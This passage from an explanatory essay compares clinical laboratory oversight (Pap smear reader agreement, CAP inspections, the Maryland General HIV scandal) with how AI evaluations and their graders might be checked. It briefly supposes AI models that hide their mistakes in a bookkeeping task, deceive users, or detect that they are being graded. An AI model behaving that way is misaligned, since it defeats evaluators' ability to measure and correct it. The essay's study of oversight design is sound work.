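They agree on 84 slides. But if each had labelled 20 slides abnormal at random, they would both say "abnormal" on 4% of slides (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "normal" on 64% (0.8 × 0.8), giving 68% agreement by luck. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually achieved:

κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends heavily on how common the abnormality is. If two readers each called five of 100 slides abnormal and had only one of those in common, they would agree on 92% of slides, but kappa would be about 0.16. A high kappa also doesn't show that either reader is right, since two readers with the same training can miss the same lesions.

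*Interobserver Reproducibility of Cervical Cytologic and Histologic Interpretations* (Stoler and Schiffman, 2001) compared two readings of 4,948 liquid-based Pap slides from a large US trial. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46, a level researchers usually call moderate. Readers disagreed most about a category for cells that look odd but may be harmless. When the first reader chose it, the second agreed only 43% of the time. The federal proficiency test has no such category, so it doesn't test the judgement on which readers differ most.

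### How laboratories manage disagreement

The best-supported remedy is a second reading. *Evaluation of 12 Strategies for Obtaining Second Opinions* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used the breast biopsy answers to simulate second readings. When two pathologists read every case independently and a third settled their disagreements, the rate of wrong diagnoses fell from 24.7% to 18.1%. Second opinions helped least with atypia, where they were most needed, and more than a third of atypia cases were still misdiagnosed under every strategy.

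Some laboratories take difficult cases to a consensus conference, where several pathologists discuss the slide. This gives the patient one answer, and one pathologist may notice cells that the others overlooked. But a confident senior colleague can sway the others, and once the group has agreed, the record may not show that the case was close. There is less evidence for conferences than for independent readings.

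Laboratories must re-screen at least 10% of the Pap smear slides they have called normal. This catches few individual errors. In CDC's example of a laboratory that misses five abnormal slides among 980 it calls normal, a random tenth has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. If the second reader also overlooks one abnormal slide in five, the chance of finding at least one falls to 34%.

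Gill (2012), in a public comment to a federal advisory committee, gave a reason to doubt the second readers. One laboratory re-screened 200,000 tests over three months, about 3,000 for each of its 65 cytotechnologists, and reported no errors by 33 of them. If 2.5% of slides were abnormal, each cytotechnologist would have missed about four even at CDC's best achievable miss rate of 5%. The absence of reported errors for half of them suggests that the second readers missed abnormal slides too.

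Re-screening can catch more errors if it concentrates on cases where they are likely. New York requires the sample to include patients at higher risk of cervical cancer (Wadsworth Center, 2015). The rule exempts laboratories that employ only pathologists, although they must have some other programme for detecting errors. Pathologists working alone do worst on the federal test, so the exemption removes re-screening where it might catch the most errors.

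Workload limits are meant to prevent errors from haste and fatigue. CLIA allows at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and supervisors must set a limit for each reader and review it every six months. The legal maximum has not been proven safe, and it was the daily quota at Central Pathology, which California closed. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with one computer-assisted device and 170 with another.

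Laboratories also compare smears with later biopsies. When a woman is found to have a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine her normal smears from the previous five years. This is an efficient way to find misses because these patients probably had abnormalities that could be missed. But the reviewer knows the later diagnosis, and may see abnormal cells that nobody could fairly have been expected to notice. Biopsies also need interpreting, and Stoler and Schiffman found a kappa of 0.46 for small cervical biopsies too, so experts can also disagree about the biopsy used to check a smear.

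If a review changes a diagnosis in a way that affects the patient's care, the laboratory must issue an amended report, which helps the patient if it comes in time. The number of amended reports is hard to interpret as a measure of quality, because a laboratory that never reviews its past diagnoses will have very few.

### What could graders of transcripts borrow?

Independent second readings would be easy to adopt and would reveal a lot. Suppose the two graders of the bookkeeping assistant work separately and each finds 14 of the 200 replies deceptive, but only eight replies are flagged by both. Each grader reports a rate of 7%. They agree on 94% of replies, and kappa is 0.54. The rate is 4% if a reply counts only when both graders flag it and 10% if one flag is enough. An evaluator that publishes only the 7% hides how much the result depends on that rule.

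Re-screening would also be cheaper than in a laboratory, because another AI model could reread all the replies that the graders had passed. Copies of one model would be poor second readers of each other, since they would probably overlook the same things. Workload limits make sense for people reading long transcripts, but there's no obvious reason to apply them to software. Graders could discuss borderline cases in a conference, provided they record their separate answers first.

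An evaluator could set its graders an examination like the one for Pap smears. Every grader would read the same fixed transcripts, which avoids several problems of testing with live models, such as responses that vary between graders or a model detecting that it is being graded. But the examination would test only how well graders read transcripts. A grader can be right about every reply and still report too low a rate of deception if the tasks never gave the model a reason to deceive, just as a perfect reader of Pap smears will miss a cancer if the doctor collected no abnormal cells. The examination would also have to include some transcripts that graders dispute, or the only lies in it would be blatant ones.

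The biopsy is the hardest part to replace in AI evaluation. The model's working notes help somewhat, but evaluators have to interpret those too, and a model may deceive without writing down its reasons. When a developer has deliberately trained a tendency into a model, evaluators can know what the tendency is, but that doesn't establish whether a particular ambiguous reply was an instance of it.

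So far, developers mostly check AI graders against human scores. In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that generates test conversations and has an AI model score how strongly each one shows a given behaviour. Its researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with those of 11 AI graders. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with the researchers most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came next with 0.75.

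Correlation is a weaker standard than agreement. A grader that scored every transcript two points too high would still correlate perfectly with human graders, but would produce a higher rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 agreed with people especially well at the two ends of the scale, much as pathologists agree about invasive cancer and clearly benign tissue. It considered the extremes most important because evaluators often use a cut-off score to decide whether a behaviour is present. But the cut-off usually falls in the middle, so whether the reported rate is 4% or 10% depends on the transcripts that graders find hardest to score.

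## Who inspects laboratories, and who checks the inspectors?

Laboratory inspectors also have to judge whether an incomplete record or a slightly unusual procedure counts as a fault. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), whose inspectors are mostly volunteers from other laboratories, considers this judgement the hardest part of inspection to standardise. According to CAP's *Laboratory Accreditation Manual* (2023), its programme began in 1961 and accredits more than 8,000 laboratories, over 600 of them outside the United States. As a condition of accreditation, each laboratory must supply a trained inspection team at least once every two years if CAP asks.

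### A CAP inspection, step by step

CAP has 21 checklists with about 2,800 requirements, which it usually revises once a year. Each laboratory receives the requirements that apply to its tests. Inspectors use the same lists, so the laboratory knows in advance what they will look for.

CAP then screens for known conflicts of interest and chooses a team leader, usually a pathologist, from a laboratory of similar size and complexity. The leader recruits the rest of the team. Five fields, including molecular pathology and tissue typing, need specialist inspectors. CAP's own employees inspect some small laboratories, such as those that do only basic testing in hospitals with 150 beds or fewer.

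The inspection team's leader and the laboratory agree on a date for the first inspection. Later inspections take place in the 90 days before the accreditation anniversary. According to CAP (2025), US laboratories get two weeks' notice of a routine inspection. The team also phones an hour before it arrives.

CAP tells inspectors to spend more time watching and questioning staff than reading documents in a separate room. Inspectors can follow a specimen from the doctor's order to the final report, or ask a technologist to teach them how an instrument works. Inspectors don't have time to read two years of records, so they take samples from the beginning, middle and end of the period.

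Suppose an inspector picks glucose. She might choose three weeks of records, check that staff ran the controls each day, and see what they did when a control came out wrong. CAP also gives her a list of the laboratory's proficiency-testing scores below 100% in the last six rounds. She checks that the laboratory investigated each one, and looks for signs of special handling, such as staff running the proficiency-testing samples twice. Meanwhile, the team leader interviews the laboratory director, a hospital executive and a doctor who represents the medical staff, for 15 to 20 minutes each. One aim is to find out whether the director has enough authority to fix problems.

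Inspectors grade each fault by its possible consequences. A *Phase I* deficiency may lower the quality of the service but does not endanger anyone, and the laboratory must describe how it corrected the fault. A *Phase II* deficiency may seriously affect quality, endanger patients or staff, or break a regulation, so the laboratory must also send proof of the correction, such as completed logs. Inspectors can also make recommendations, which the laboratory may ignore. Inspectors use their judgement when a record is partly complete, but they must cite a deficiency if a temperature log has gaps every weekend and nobody has addressed them.

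The team presents its findings at a closing meeting, and the leader sends CAP comments that the laboratory does not see. The laboratory has 30 days to respond. It can challenge a deficiency, but only with records that existed before the inspection. A CAP technical specialist and a regional commissioner review the response, and the commissioner can remove a deficiency or turn a recommendation into one. CAP's accreditation committee then decides, normally within 50 days of the inspection. CAP speeds up its review if the team cited more than 2.5% of the applicable Phase II requirements or found a problem with the director. It may then re-inspect the laboratory, put it on probation, or suspend or deny its accreditation.

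In the alternate year, the laboratory inspects itself with CAP's materials, corrects any problems it finds and keeps the records for the next inspection team. CAP announced in an October 2025 podcast episode, *Lone Star Lab Success and Lab Leadership*, that laboratories no longer have to send in the form confirming this unless CAP asks for it.

### Colleagues as inspectors

Volunteer inspectors who do the same work every day know the current instruments and where staff are likely to cut corners. CAP argues that its specialists can also give practical advice. The inspectors often take ideas back to their own laboratories.

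The main evidence on this system's weaknesses comes from *Clinical Lab Quality* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. It reports that full-time inspectors at other organisations did between 30 and about 200 inspections a year, while a volunteer for the College of American Pathologists (CAP) did about one. Training was optional for the volunteers, and two-thirds of those who had recently inspected a laboratory had received no formal training in the preceding three to five years.

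GAO also worried about professional ties. The inspection team's leader typically brought several of his or her own employees, who might not feel able to object if the leader reduced a deficiency to a recommendation. Until April 2006, CAP's policy did not bar competitors from inspecting each other or inspectors from asking for business at the end of a visit. GAO interviewed only nine CAP inspectors, all of whom had helped inspect Maryland General Hospital, where staff complaints had exposed unreliable testing. Their remarks illustrate how leniency could arise but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

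CAP has since made training compulsory for inspectors, who can do it online. They may not solicit business or inspect a laboratory if they have close personal, family, business or professional relationships with anyone there. CAP also sends an employee to a small random sample of inspections to watch the team, check 20 requirements independently and compare the results.

These changes address the lack of training and the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they do not give volunteers more practice. The leader is still supposed to be a peer of the laboratory's director and may still be a competitor, since CAP says it trusts inspectors to be objective. In its suggested remarks for the closing meeting, CAP describes the main objective as "not to find deficiencies". This may make staff more open about their problems, but it also makes it easier for an inspector to let a colleague off.

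### Deemed status and the choice of inspector

CMS grants deemed status by comparing an accreditor's requirements, taken as a whole, with the main requirements of CLIA. Approval lasts up to six years, and CAP has received the full six at every renewal.

GAO's figures from 2004 and 2005 show how much the inspecting bodies differed.

| Inspecting body | Mainly inspects | Inspectors | Advance notice | Requirements it classed as serious |
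|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agencies, for CMS | Doctors' offices | Employees | Up to 2 weeks | 8% |
| COLA | Doctors' offices | Employees | 12 weeks | 20% |
| CAP | Hospitals | Mostly volunteers | 7 weeks on average | 80% |
| Joint Commission | Hospitals | Employees | 4 weeks | 100% |
| New York | Hospitals | Employees | None | No such class |
| Washington State | Doctors' offices | Employees | 4 weeks | No such class |

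Each body defined "serious" differently, so the last column can't be used to rank them by strictness. The Joint Commission cited about 90% of its laboratories for at least one "serious" fault in 2004, but considered only about 5% to be out of compliance with a significant number of requirements.

The four smaller accreditors have far fewer clients. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) covers the year to September 2021 and lists 226 laboratories accredited by AABB, which specialises in blood banks, and 120 by ASHI, which specialises in tissue typing. ACHC had 116, and A2LA, which CMS approved in 2014, had four.

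COLA puts particular emphasis on education. Its inspectors are most often medical technologists, according to PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists. COLA encouraged laboratories to assess themselves and send in the results before an inspection, and about a fifth of those it inspected in 2004 did so. Inspectors found fewer deficiencies at these laboratories, perhaps because the staff had already corrected some, or because careful laboratories were more likely to volunteer.

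Prices are hard to compare. CAP calculates its annual fee from each laboratory's departments, tests, structure and complexity, and gives estimates on request. Proficiency testing costs extra. CAP laboratories also give up staff time whenever they have to send out an inspection team, while laboratories that choose COLA or a state agency do not.

In most states, a laboratory can choose the inspecting body it expects to be most lenient. The main safeguards are that CMS compares each accreditor's requirements with CLIA's, and that the federal pass marks in proficiency testing apply whoever does the inspecting. Reputation may also discourage some laboratories from choosing the most lenient accreditor, since CAP advertises its programme as the most rigorous.

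GAO found that CMS had neglected the first safeguard. CMS's reviews of CAP, COLA, the Joint Commission and Washington State that were due between 1997 and 2001 were about 40 months late on average, and all four kept operating in the meantime. The Joint Commission changed its requirements significantly in January 2004. CMS approved the changes six months later but did not examine them in depth until early 2005, when it found that they were weaker than CLIA in several critical areas. CMS blamed a shortage of staff. The CLIA office had shrunk from 29 posts to 21 despite holding about $70 million in unspent laboratory fees, because staffing limits applied regardless of its funds.

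A laboratory could also keep testing after its accreditor had rejected it. From 1998 to 2004, 81 laboratories lost their accreditation. CMS sanctioned only nine of them, and about half of the 81 were still doing moderate- or high-complexity testing when GAO asked. Some may have corrected their faults, but CMS could not say what its regional offices had done about these laboratories.

New York and Washington State run CLIA-exempt programmes, in which the state inspects laboratories under its own rules once CMS has found those rules at least equivalent to the federal ones. When GAO studied New York's programme, it covered the state's larger hospital laboratories, while smaller laboratories, including those in doctors' offices, remained under CLIA. Laboratories in New York cannot avoid state inspection by choosing a private accreditor, because the state does not accept accreditation as grounds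 for a licence.

### Validation surveys

CMS checks accreditors through validation surveys, in which state inspectors re-inspect a sample of accredited laboratories within 90 days of the accreditor's visit. According to GAO, CMS required these surveys for 5% of the laboratories that accreditors inspected in a year.

The inspectors look for *condition-level* deficiencies, which are faults that harm the accuracy and reliability of patients' results, or could do so. If they find one, CMS considers whether it was probably there during the accreditor's inspection. If it was, and the accreditor did not record it, the laboratory counts as a disparity. The *disparity rate* is

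laboratories with a missed serious deficiency ÷ all laboratories in the validation sample.

If the rate reaches 20% over a year, CMS must reconsider the accreditor's approval. It can also start a review below that rate if the surveys point to widespread problems.

This threshold is very lenient because the sample includes laboratories with no serious deficiencies. Suppose state inspectors re-inspect 100 laboratories and find serious deficiencies in ten, and the accreditor had missed all ten. Its disparity rate would be 10%, half the threshold. An accreditor can reach 20% only if at least a fifth of its sampled laboratories have serious deficiencies. In 2004, state agencies found such deficiencies in 6.3% of the laboratories they inspected themselves.

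From 1999 to 2003, validation surveys found serious deficiencies that accreditors had missed in 64 of 1,371 laboratories, a disparity rate of 4.7%. Judging how well the accreditors detected serious deficiencies would also require knowing how many they caught. CMS publishes both numbers for hospital accreditation, a separate programme. In 2019, state inspectors cited 129 serious deficiencies in 99 hospitals, and the accreditors had missed 72 of them, or 56%. Laboratory accreditors may miss a smaller share, but a low disparity rate does not show that they do.

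CMS's latest report to Congress contains very little evidence about how well the laboratory accreditors perform. CMS suspended validation surveys, which check the accreditors' inspections, from March 2020 to September 2021 because of the pandemic. It counted only 29 for the 2021 fiscal year, among 15,192 accredited laboratories. At the old 5% rate, there would have been about 380. Sixteen of the surveys were of laboratories accredited by COLA, 11 by CAP, two by the Joint Commission and none by the other accreditors. CMS removed one CAP survey, which had found serious deficiencies, for administrative reasons. The only other laboratory with serious deficiencies was accredited by COLA, which had also found them.

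CMS gives COLA a disparity rate of 0%, but that figure depends on COLA's performance in one laboratory. An accreditor with a true disparity rate of 10% would have about a 19% chance of getting 0% from 16 surveys. CMS says its next report will cover 2022 to 2024.

Some validation surveys took place during the inspection they were meant to check. GAO's clearest evidence on these simultaneous surveys comes from federal reviews of state agencies' inspections between 1999 and 2003. Federal inspectors found that the state team had missed a serious deficiency in 1 of the 826 reviews they did alongside it, and in 13 of the 274 they did separately, a rate nearly 40 times as high.

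Inspectors may miss fewer faults in joint reviews because they are more careful when watched, which resembles the gap between open and blind proficiency tests. They may also miss fewer because the two teams talk to each other. A few of the faults found in separate reviews could have arisen after the first visit, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. GAO recommended fewer joint reviews of accreditors, and CMS disagreed, saying that joint reviews let inspectors learn from one another.

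CMS has since moved further towards joint reviews in its hospital programme. ASHE, an association for hospital building managers, reports that a June 2026 rule phases out separate validation surveys of hospitals and other Medicare providers, and that state inspectors will accompany the accreditors instead. This reduces the burden on hospitals, but GAO's figures suggest that it will also hide faults the accreditors miss. The rule concerns Medicare's conditions for these providers, while laboratory validation surveys come under the CLIA regulations.

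### Notice, complaints and penalties

GAO found that inspections varied even when government employees did them. In 2004, six states reported no laboratories with serious deficiencies, while South Carolina reported them in about 25% of its laboratories. Officials told GAO that part of the difference came from the inspectors. Some avoided citing serious deficiencies because they preferred to use penalties under state law or to teach new staff the rules.

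In CLP's *COLA Says GAO Report Fails to Recognize Improvements in Laboratory Quality* (2006), COLA's chief executive replied that GAO had left out data showing that serious deficiencies declined in laboratories COLA had inspected over several years. The laboratories may have improved, but they may also have learned what COLA's inspectors looked for.

Advance notice gave laboratories time to tidy up their records. Officials in two states described quality control records that were supposed to cover a long period but were all in the same handwriting and ink colour. A CAP inspector told GAO about a pathologist who had cleaned up and signed about three months of records the night before an inspection.

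CAP and the Joint Commission switched to unannounced inspections at most hospital laboratories in 2006, but CAP has since partly reversed this. CAP (2025) announced in June that the Joint Commission had agreed to let it give up to 14 days' notice at hospitals that the Commission accredits. CAP had asked for the change so that laboratories could arrange staffing, and it matches what CMS allows. Inspections after a complaint, or to follow up on earlier faults, remain unannounced. The staffing argument is reasonable, but 14 days is much longer than the one night that the pathologist in GAO's example needed.

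Surprise visits may be predictable. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* quotes CMS's complaint that healthcare facilities can work out the date because an accreditor comes in the same week every cycle, or because the facilities have ruled out so many other dates. CAP's 90-day window and its practice of letting laboratories block out dates could have the same effect.

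Complaints from staff can reveal what an inspection misses. In October 2004, CAP began requiring laboratories to display a poster explaining how to complain. Complaints rose from about 11 a month earlier that year to about 22 a month over the next three months. CAP received 290 complaints in the first 11 months of 2005, compared with 84 in all of 2003. It substantiated at least 74 of the 2005 complaints, up from 40 in 2003, and more than 100 were still open. Many laboratory workers had apparently not known where to complain, or had not dared to. CAP had also adopted a policy in July 2004 that a laboratory could lose its accreditation for retaliating against a worker. COLA introduced a similar poster in 2005, but CMS and the Joint Commission had no plans to do so.

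CMS rarely imposed penalties. From 1998 to 2004 it proposed sanctions against more than 9,000 laboratories but imposed them on only 501, because most laboratories corrected their faults in the time allowed. Giving laboratories time to correct a first offence is sensible, but inspectors found the same serious deficiency at consecutive inspections in 274 laboratories, and CMS sanctioned only 30 of those. COLA concluded that three laboratories had cheated by sending proficiency-test samples elsewhere. CMS let them continue testing because they had begun to correct the problem, even though revocation was apparently still mandatory for this offence.

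CMS agreed to act on 11 of GAO's 13 recommendations. It was already setting up annual performance reviews of the inspecting bodies and a national database of complaints. It had also begun visiting accreditors to check their systems before renewing their approval. CMS rejected the advice on joint reviews and a recommendation to hold proficiency tests four times a year. GAO had pointed out that CLIA calls for quarterly testing, with exceptions only for particular tests on technical and scientific grounds, but CMS requires three rounds a year for almost all tests.

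### Inspecting without a known answer

Most of what CAP's inspectors do requires no reference sample. They can follow a specimen, check qualifications, interview staff and see whether anyone investigated a complaint without knowing the true value of any result. They rely on known values indirectly when they review control records and proficiency-testing scores. Validation surveys need no reference sample either, but they treat the state inspectors' findings as correct, so a fault that both the state inspectors and the accreditor miss does not count as a disparity.

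An inspector could examine the invented bookkeeping evaluation in much the same way. She could follow one task from the contract to the published report, confirm that the evaluator tested the version it named, and ask a grader to teach her the scoring rules. She could also compare the computer logs with the report. Suppose the logs show that the evaluator dropped ten of its 200 tasks as faulty after seeing the model's replies, and that the model had hidden its mistake in eight of those ten. The model originally hid its mistake in 14 of 200 tasks, or 7%, but the evaluator reported six of 190, or 3.2%. The inspector can cite this as a serious deficiency even though nobody knows the model's true rate.

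Finding inspectors would be harder in AI evaluation. CAP can draw on thousands of laboratories, so it can usually avoid sending inspectors who know the staff. AI evaluation is a small field, and many of the people qualified to inspect an evaluator will work for its competitors or have worked with its staff. An accreditor could employ full-time inspectors, as COLA does, but it would have to keep their knowledge current as testing methods changed.

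## How did an accredited hospital laboratory send out unreliable HIV results?

From June 2002 to August 2003, the laboratory at Maryland General Hospital in Baltimore sent out HIV and hepatitis results for about 460 patients, although its equipment had indicated that the results might be wrong. CAP inspected the laboratory during those 14 months and accredited it. The *Baltimore Sun* made the case public on 11 March 2004, and the case prompted the congressional request for the GAO report.

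The hospital treated many poor and homeless patients and was short of money. Ronald Lepoff, who chaired CAP's accreditation commission, said the hospital had cut laboratory staff too far and had installed an administrative director who took control from the pathologist legally responsible for the laboratory (Paxton, 2005, *Maryland lab case little to learn, lots to remember*, in CAP's own magazine).

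### What a failed control means

The laboratory ran the tests on an automated analyser called the Labotech. Gutman, who headed the FDA's office for diagnostic devices, told Congress in May 2004 that the machine dispenses chemicals, incubates and washes the samples, and reads the results with an electronic eye. The manufacturer did not supply instructions for particular tests, so each laboratory had to program its own.

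In a typical HIV test of this kind, the patient's serum goes into a small well coated with proteins from the virus. If the serum contains antibodies to HIV, they stick to the proteins. The machine washes away everything else and adds chemicals that darken the well more when it holds more antibody. A reading above a cut-off counts as positive. In each run, the laboratory includes a positive control, which contains HIV antibodies, and a negative control, which does not.

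Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the positive control reads 0.2 when it should read at least 0.8. The machine may have skipped a chemical or washed too hard, and samples from infected patients in the same run could also read below 0.3. The failed control shows that the run can't reliably distinguish infected from uninfected people, though not which patients' results are wrong, or whether any are. The laboratory therefore has to discard all the results, fix the fault and test everyone again.

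Staff at Maryland General apparently changed the control values to bring them into the acceptable range, according to Westgard's (2004) digest of the *Sun*'s reporting, *Facts of the Maryland General Healthcare Scandal*. In the example, somebody would replace the 0.2 with 0.9, so the record would show a valid run and the laboratory could report every patient's result. Paxton adds that the laboratory ignored confirmatory tests that conflicted with its own results.

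The doctors had no way of noticing that the results were unreliable, because a report shows the patient's result but not the control readings. HIV and hepatitis C can both go for years without obvious symptoms, so a negative result for an infected patient looks plausible. A positive HIV screening test normally leads to a second test by another method, which can catch a false positive, but nobody routinely repeats a negative test.

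Former staff blamed the machine. Kristin Turner, a technician, told the *Sun* that it failed its self-test and that three of every five tests were wrong. The FDA tentatively blamed the laboratory. Gutman said that about 2,500 of the analysers were in use worldwide and generally seemed safe and effective, although the FDA was still investigating two European reports of problems from the 1990s. Whether the cause was a bad part, bad programming or poor training, the laboratory should have stopped reporting results until the controls passed.

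### Who had looked

The main official chronology comes from Tunis (2004), in *Laboratory Operations at Maryland General Hospital*, the testimony of CMS's chief clinical officer.

| Date | Inspectors | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | The state, on behalf of CMS | Serious deficiencies in quality assurance and in the laboratory director's work |
| April 2003 | CAP | Deficiencies in management and quality assurance, which Tunis calls minor |
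| January 2004 | The state, after Turner's complaint | Serious deficiencies in quality control for HIV and hepatitis C tests |
| March 2004 | The state, CMS and the Joint Commission | Six serious deficiencies under CLIA, and failures in the hospital's own oversight |
| April 2004 | CAP | Much the same as the March inspectors |

The first two inspections took place while the laboratory was sending out the suspect results. Both teams saw that its system for catching errors was not working, but neither found the failed controls. In 2003, CAP's 13 inspectors cited nine deficiencies. According to Westgard, the laboratory had not followed its quality-assurance plan for a year, and its medical director had not monitored quality control. CAP gave the laboratory 30 days to correct the faults and renewed its accreditation after receiving documents saying that it had done so. Those documents were poor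 evidence because they came from a laboratory that falsified its control records.

The certificate read "Accredited with Distinction". Newspapers called this CAP's highest rating, but it was the standard wording for every laboratory that CAP accredited.

CAP's team would have had more reason for suspicion if it had known what the state found five months earlier. The laboratory had already promised to correct similar faults and evidently had not. But Tunis says that none of the oversight bodies had the others' findings. In April 2004 the state asked for CAP's 2003 report, but got it only after Nelson Sabatini, Maryland's health secretary, threatened to stop accepting CAP's accreditation of laboratories in the state.

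The Joint Commission accredited the hospital, and CAP accredited its laboratory. The Joint Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, called his organisation's part in the case a failure of communication at the June 2006 House hearing where GAO presented its report. He said others had not told the Joint Commission about the problems, but that it should have had a system for finding out.

The hospital had the most warning. Its managers had received complaints and incident reports, outside customers had cancelled contracts with the laboratory, and an accident had exposed an employee to blood. Tunis reports that the managers took no action and did not check whether the laboratory made the corrections it had promised in 2002. Tunis also reports that the governing body did not know about the faulty equipment or the suspect results.

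### Two complaints

Theresa Williams, the laboratory's lead technologist, and several colleagues wrote to the state and the hospital in July 2002, about a month after the analysers came into use. According to Westgard, her allegations in that letter and in a second account in 2004 included an untrained clerk doing high-complexity tests, wrong control samples used because the right ones cost too much, and threats to dismiss anyone who talked to inspectors. State officials later said the 2002 letter was too vague to lead them to the problems, and they did not pass it on to CAP. Williams eventually left.

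On 12 March 2003, part of a Labotech fell and splashed Turner with patients' blood. She later tested positive for HIV and hepatitis C and sued, alleging that the accident had infected her. In December 2003, after losing her job, she wrote to health officials that staff were altering the control results. State inspectors visited the laboratory in January 2004 and confirmed that they were.

The earlier inspectors could have examined the same records, but the state knew from Turner's letter which ones to look at. This partly answers Pennell Painter, a laboratory director who told Paxton that nobody could reasonably expect an ordinary inspection to uncover such problems. In an ordinary inspection, inspectors sample records from hundreds of tests, and falsified controls look normal. But an inspector who already suspects one analyser can compare its records with what the staff remember.

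Turner could be specific partly because she had already left. GAO's witness, Leslie Aronovitz, told the hearing that laboratory workers feared detailed complaints would identify them, since only a few people might work with a particular machine. Workers who leave out details to stay anonymous may therefore send complaints that officials consider too vague to investigate.

Even after the inspection, the information spread slowly. The state told CMS's regional office in March, when reporters had begun asking questions. CAP learned of the case from the newspaper. Patients also found out in March, about seven months after the laboratory stopped doing the tests. In Capital News Service's *State officials say hospital took too long* (2004), Sabatini says the hospital should have told patients in January. The hospital's spokesman replied that a general call for retesting would have alarmed people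 who might not be affected.

CMS then withdrew the laboratory's deemed status and put it under state supervision. CAP suspended its accreditation for chemistry and bedside testing for 30 days. The hospital's president and the laboratory's medical director resigned in April. The Advocate (2004) reported in September that the laboratory was again complying with Medicare's rules.

### Unreliable or wrong?

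The hospital at first offered retests to the 460 patients. At the end of March it was still looking for 180 of them, according to The Advocate's *Maryland hospital still seeks 180 patients for HIV, hepatitis retests* (2004). It later widened the offer to more than 2,000 people, and by mid-May it had retested over 1,000. Two people whose HIV tests had been negative were now positive, and so were three whose hepatitis tests had been negative. Cummings (2004), in *Introduction of the Clinical Laboratory Compliance Improvement Act of 2004*, said in October that retesting had confirmed the overwhelming majority of the results. (At the 2006 hearing, Elijah Cummings, the local congressman, said that more than 2,000 patients had received invalid results. He may have been thinking of the number offered retests.)

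All 460 results were unreliable because the laboratory had no good grounds for believing them when it sent them out, but far fewer seem to have been wrong. Even the five results that changed on retesting may not all have been laboratory errors, since some of these people could have caught the virus between the two tests.

The high rate of agreement is weaker evidence of the Labotech's accuracy than it seems. Most people who take an HIV test are not infected, so a machine that missed many infections could still give nearly everyone the correct result, just as a careless reader of Pap smears could. To judge how well the Labotech had worked, investigators would have needed to know how many infected people it had tested and how many of them had tested positive.

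### What changed afterwards

Sabatini told Congress that the case was a symptom of a failing system, in which four oversight bodies shared responsibility and so nobody was accountable. CMS and CAP thought it was an aberration, largely because the laboratory had tried so hard to hide its problems. Cummings pointed out that a second Maryland laboratory accredited by CAP had since lost its accreditation and state licence over longstanding faults in testing for cervical cancer and sexually transmitted diseases. Aronovitz said that GAO had found no other case as glaring, but GAO had studied the oversight system without testing the quality of any laboratory's work.

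The table shows which reforms the record up to the June 2006 hearing confirms.

| Reform | Status by June 2006 |
|---|---|
| Notices telling staff how to complain | Compulsory in CAP laboratories since October 2004; COLA said it required them too |
| Protection against retaliation | CAP and the Joint Commission could withdraw accreditation from a laboratory that punished a complainant |
| Unannounced inspections | CAP was about to make nearly all of its inspections unannounced, a policy it has since relaxed |
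| Information sharing | CMS had met with all the accreditors since 2004 and began tracking complaints electronically in March 2006; accreditors were to get access eventually |
| Federal law protecting laboratory whistleblowers | Still only a bill |

The evidence is strongest for the notices, because complaints to CAP roughly doubled. According to Paxton, perhaps 10% of the calls, or about two a month from some 6,000 laboratories, pointed to a potentially serious problem. Most of the other entries show only that a policy existed. Aronovitz said that she was surprised by how much still needed to happen, and that communication between the oversight bodies was weaker than it should be.

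Cummings's bill would have banned retaliation against laboratory workers, let them sue over retaliation in federal court, required complaint notices and information sharing, and fined anyone who warned a laboratory of an inspection up to $2,000. Without such a law, workers' protection depended on their state and on the accreditor, whose threats may deter a hospital from retaliating but do not compensate a technician who has lost her job.

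There are two serious objections to the reforms. Kent Lewandrowski, a pathologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Paxton that the rules were not designed to detect fraud and that no affordable amount of regulation could prevent every such case. Westgard (2004) argues in *A Few Bad Apples or the Tip of the Iceberg?* that surprise inspections would make laboratory staff more fearful and even less likely to speak up. Complaints to CAP rose before it introduced unannounced inspections nationally, so the increase doesn't show whether those inspections discourage staff from speaking up.

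### When the staff know more than the inspectors

The inspectors at Maryland General relied on records that the laboratory could alter and on staff whom managers had frightened into silence. The technicians saw the controls fail, and some tried to tell the hospital and the state more than a year before anyone acted. Overseers who don't hear from laboratory staff will miss much of what they know, because the staff are there for every run and inspectors visit for only a few days every two years.

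An AI evaluator's employees would be in the same position. Suppose the bookkeeping evaluator mixes 20 transcripts containing known lies into each batch, and its rules require the graders to catch at least 18. They catch 12. A manager with a deadline changes the figure to 18 and sends the client the usual report, with a rate of 7%. The client and an accreditor's inspector would see a valid batch, but the graders would know that it had failed.

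The graders would need someone outside their company to report problems to, and a confidentiality agreement with the model's developer should not prevent them from reporting. Anonymity would protect them less than it protects hospital staff, because only two or three people at an evaluator may have been able to see a particular batch. An accreditor could reduce the risk of exposing them by requiring evaluators to send it a copy of every control result as soon as the graders finish. It could then check a complaint against its own copies instead of asking the evaluator for the records, which would reveal that somebody had complained.

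## Do accreditation and proficiency testing make results more accurate?

The failure at Maryland General shows that an accredited laboratory can send out unreliable results, but one case can't show whether accredited laboratories do better overall. Defenders of the system make three claims: that proficiency scores rise as laboratories gain experience, that accredited laboratories score higher than others, and that patients get more accurate results. The third claim has the least evidence, although patients benefit only if it is true.

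### Scores rise with participation

New York added two hormones, LH and FSH, to its proficiency-testing programme. Doctors measure both when investigating infertility. Rej reports the scores from the first two rounds, four months apart.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Average LH score | 80.1% | 91.4% |
| Laboratories failing LH | 19 | 6 |
| Average FSH score | 85.3% | 96.6% |
| Laboratories failing FSH | 10 | 1 |

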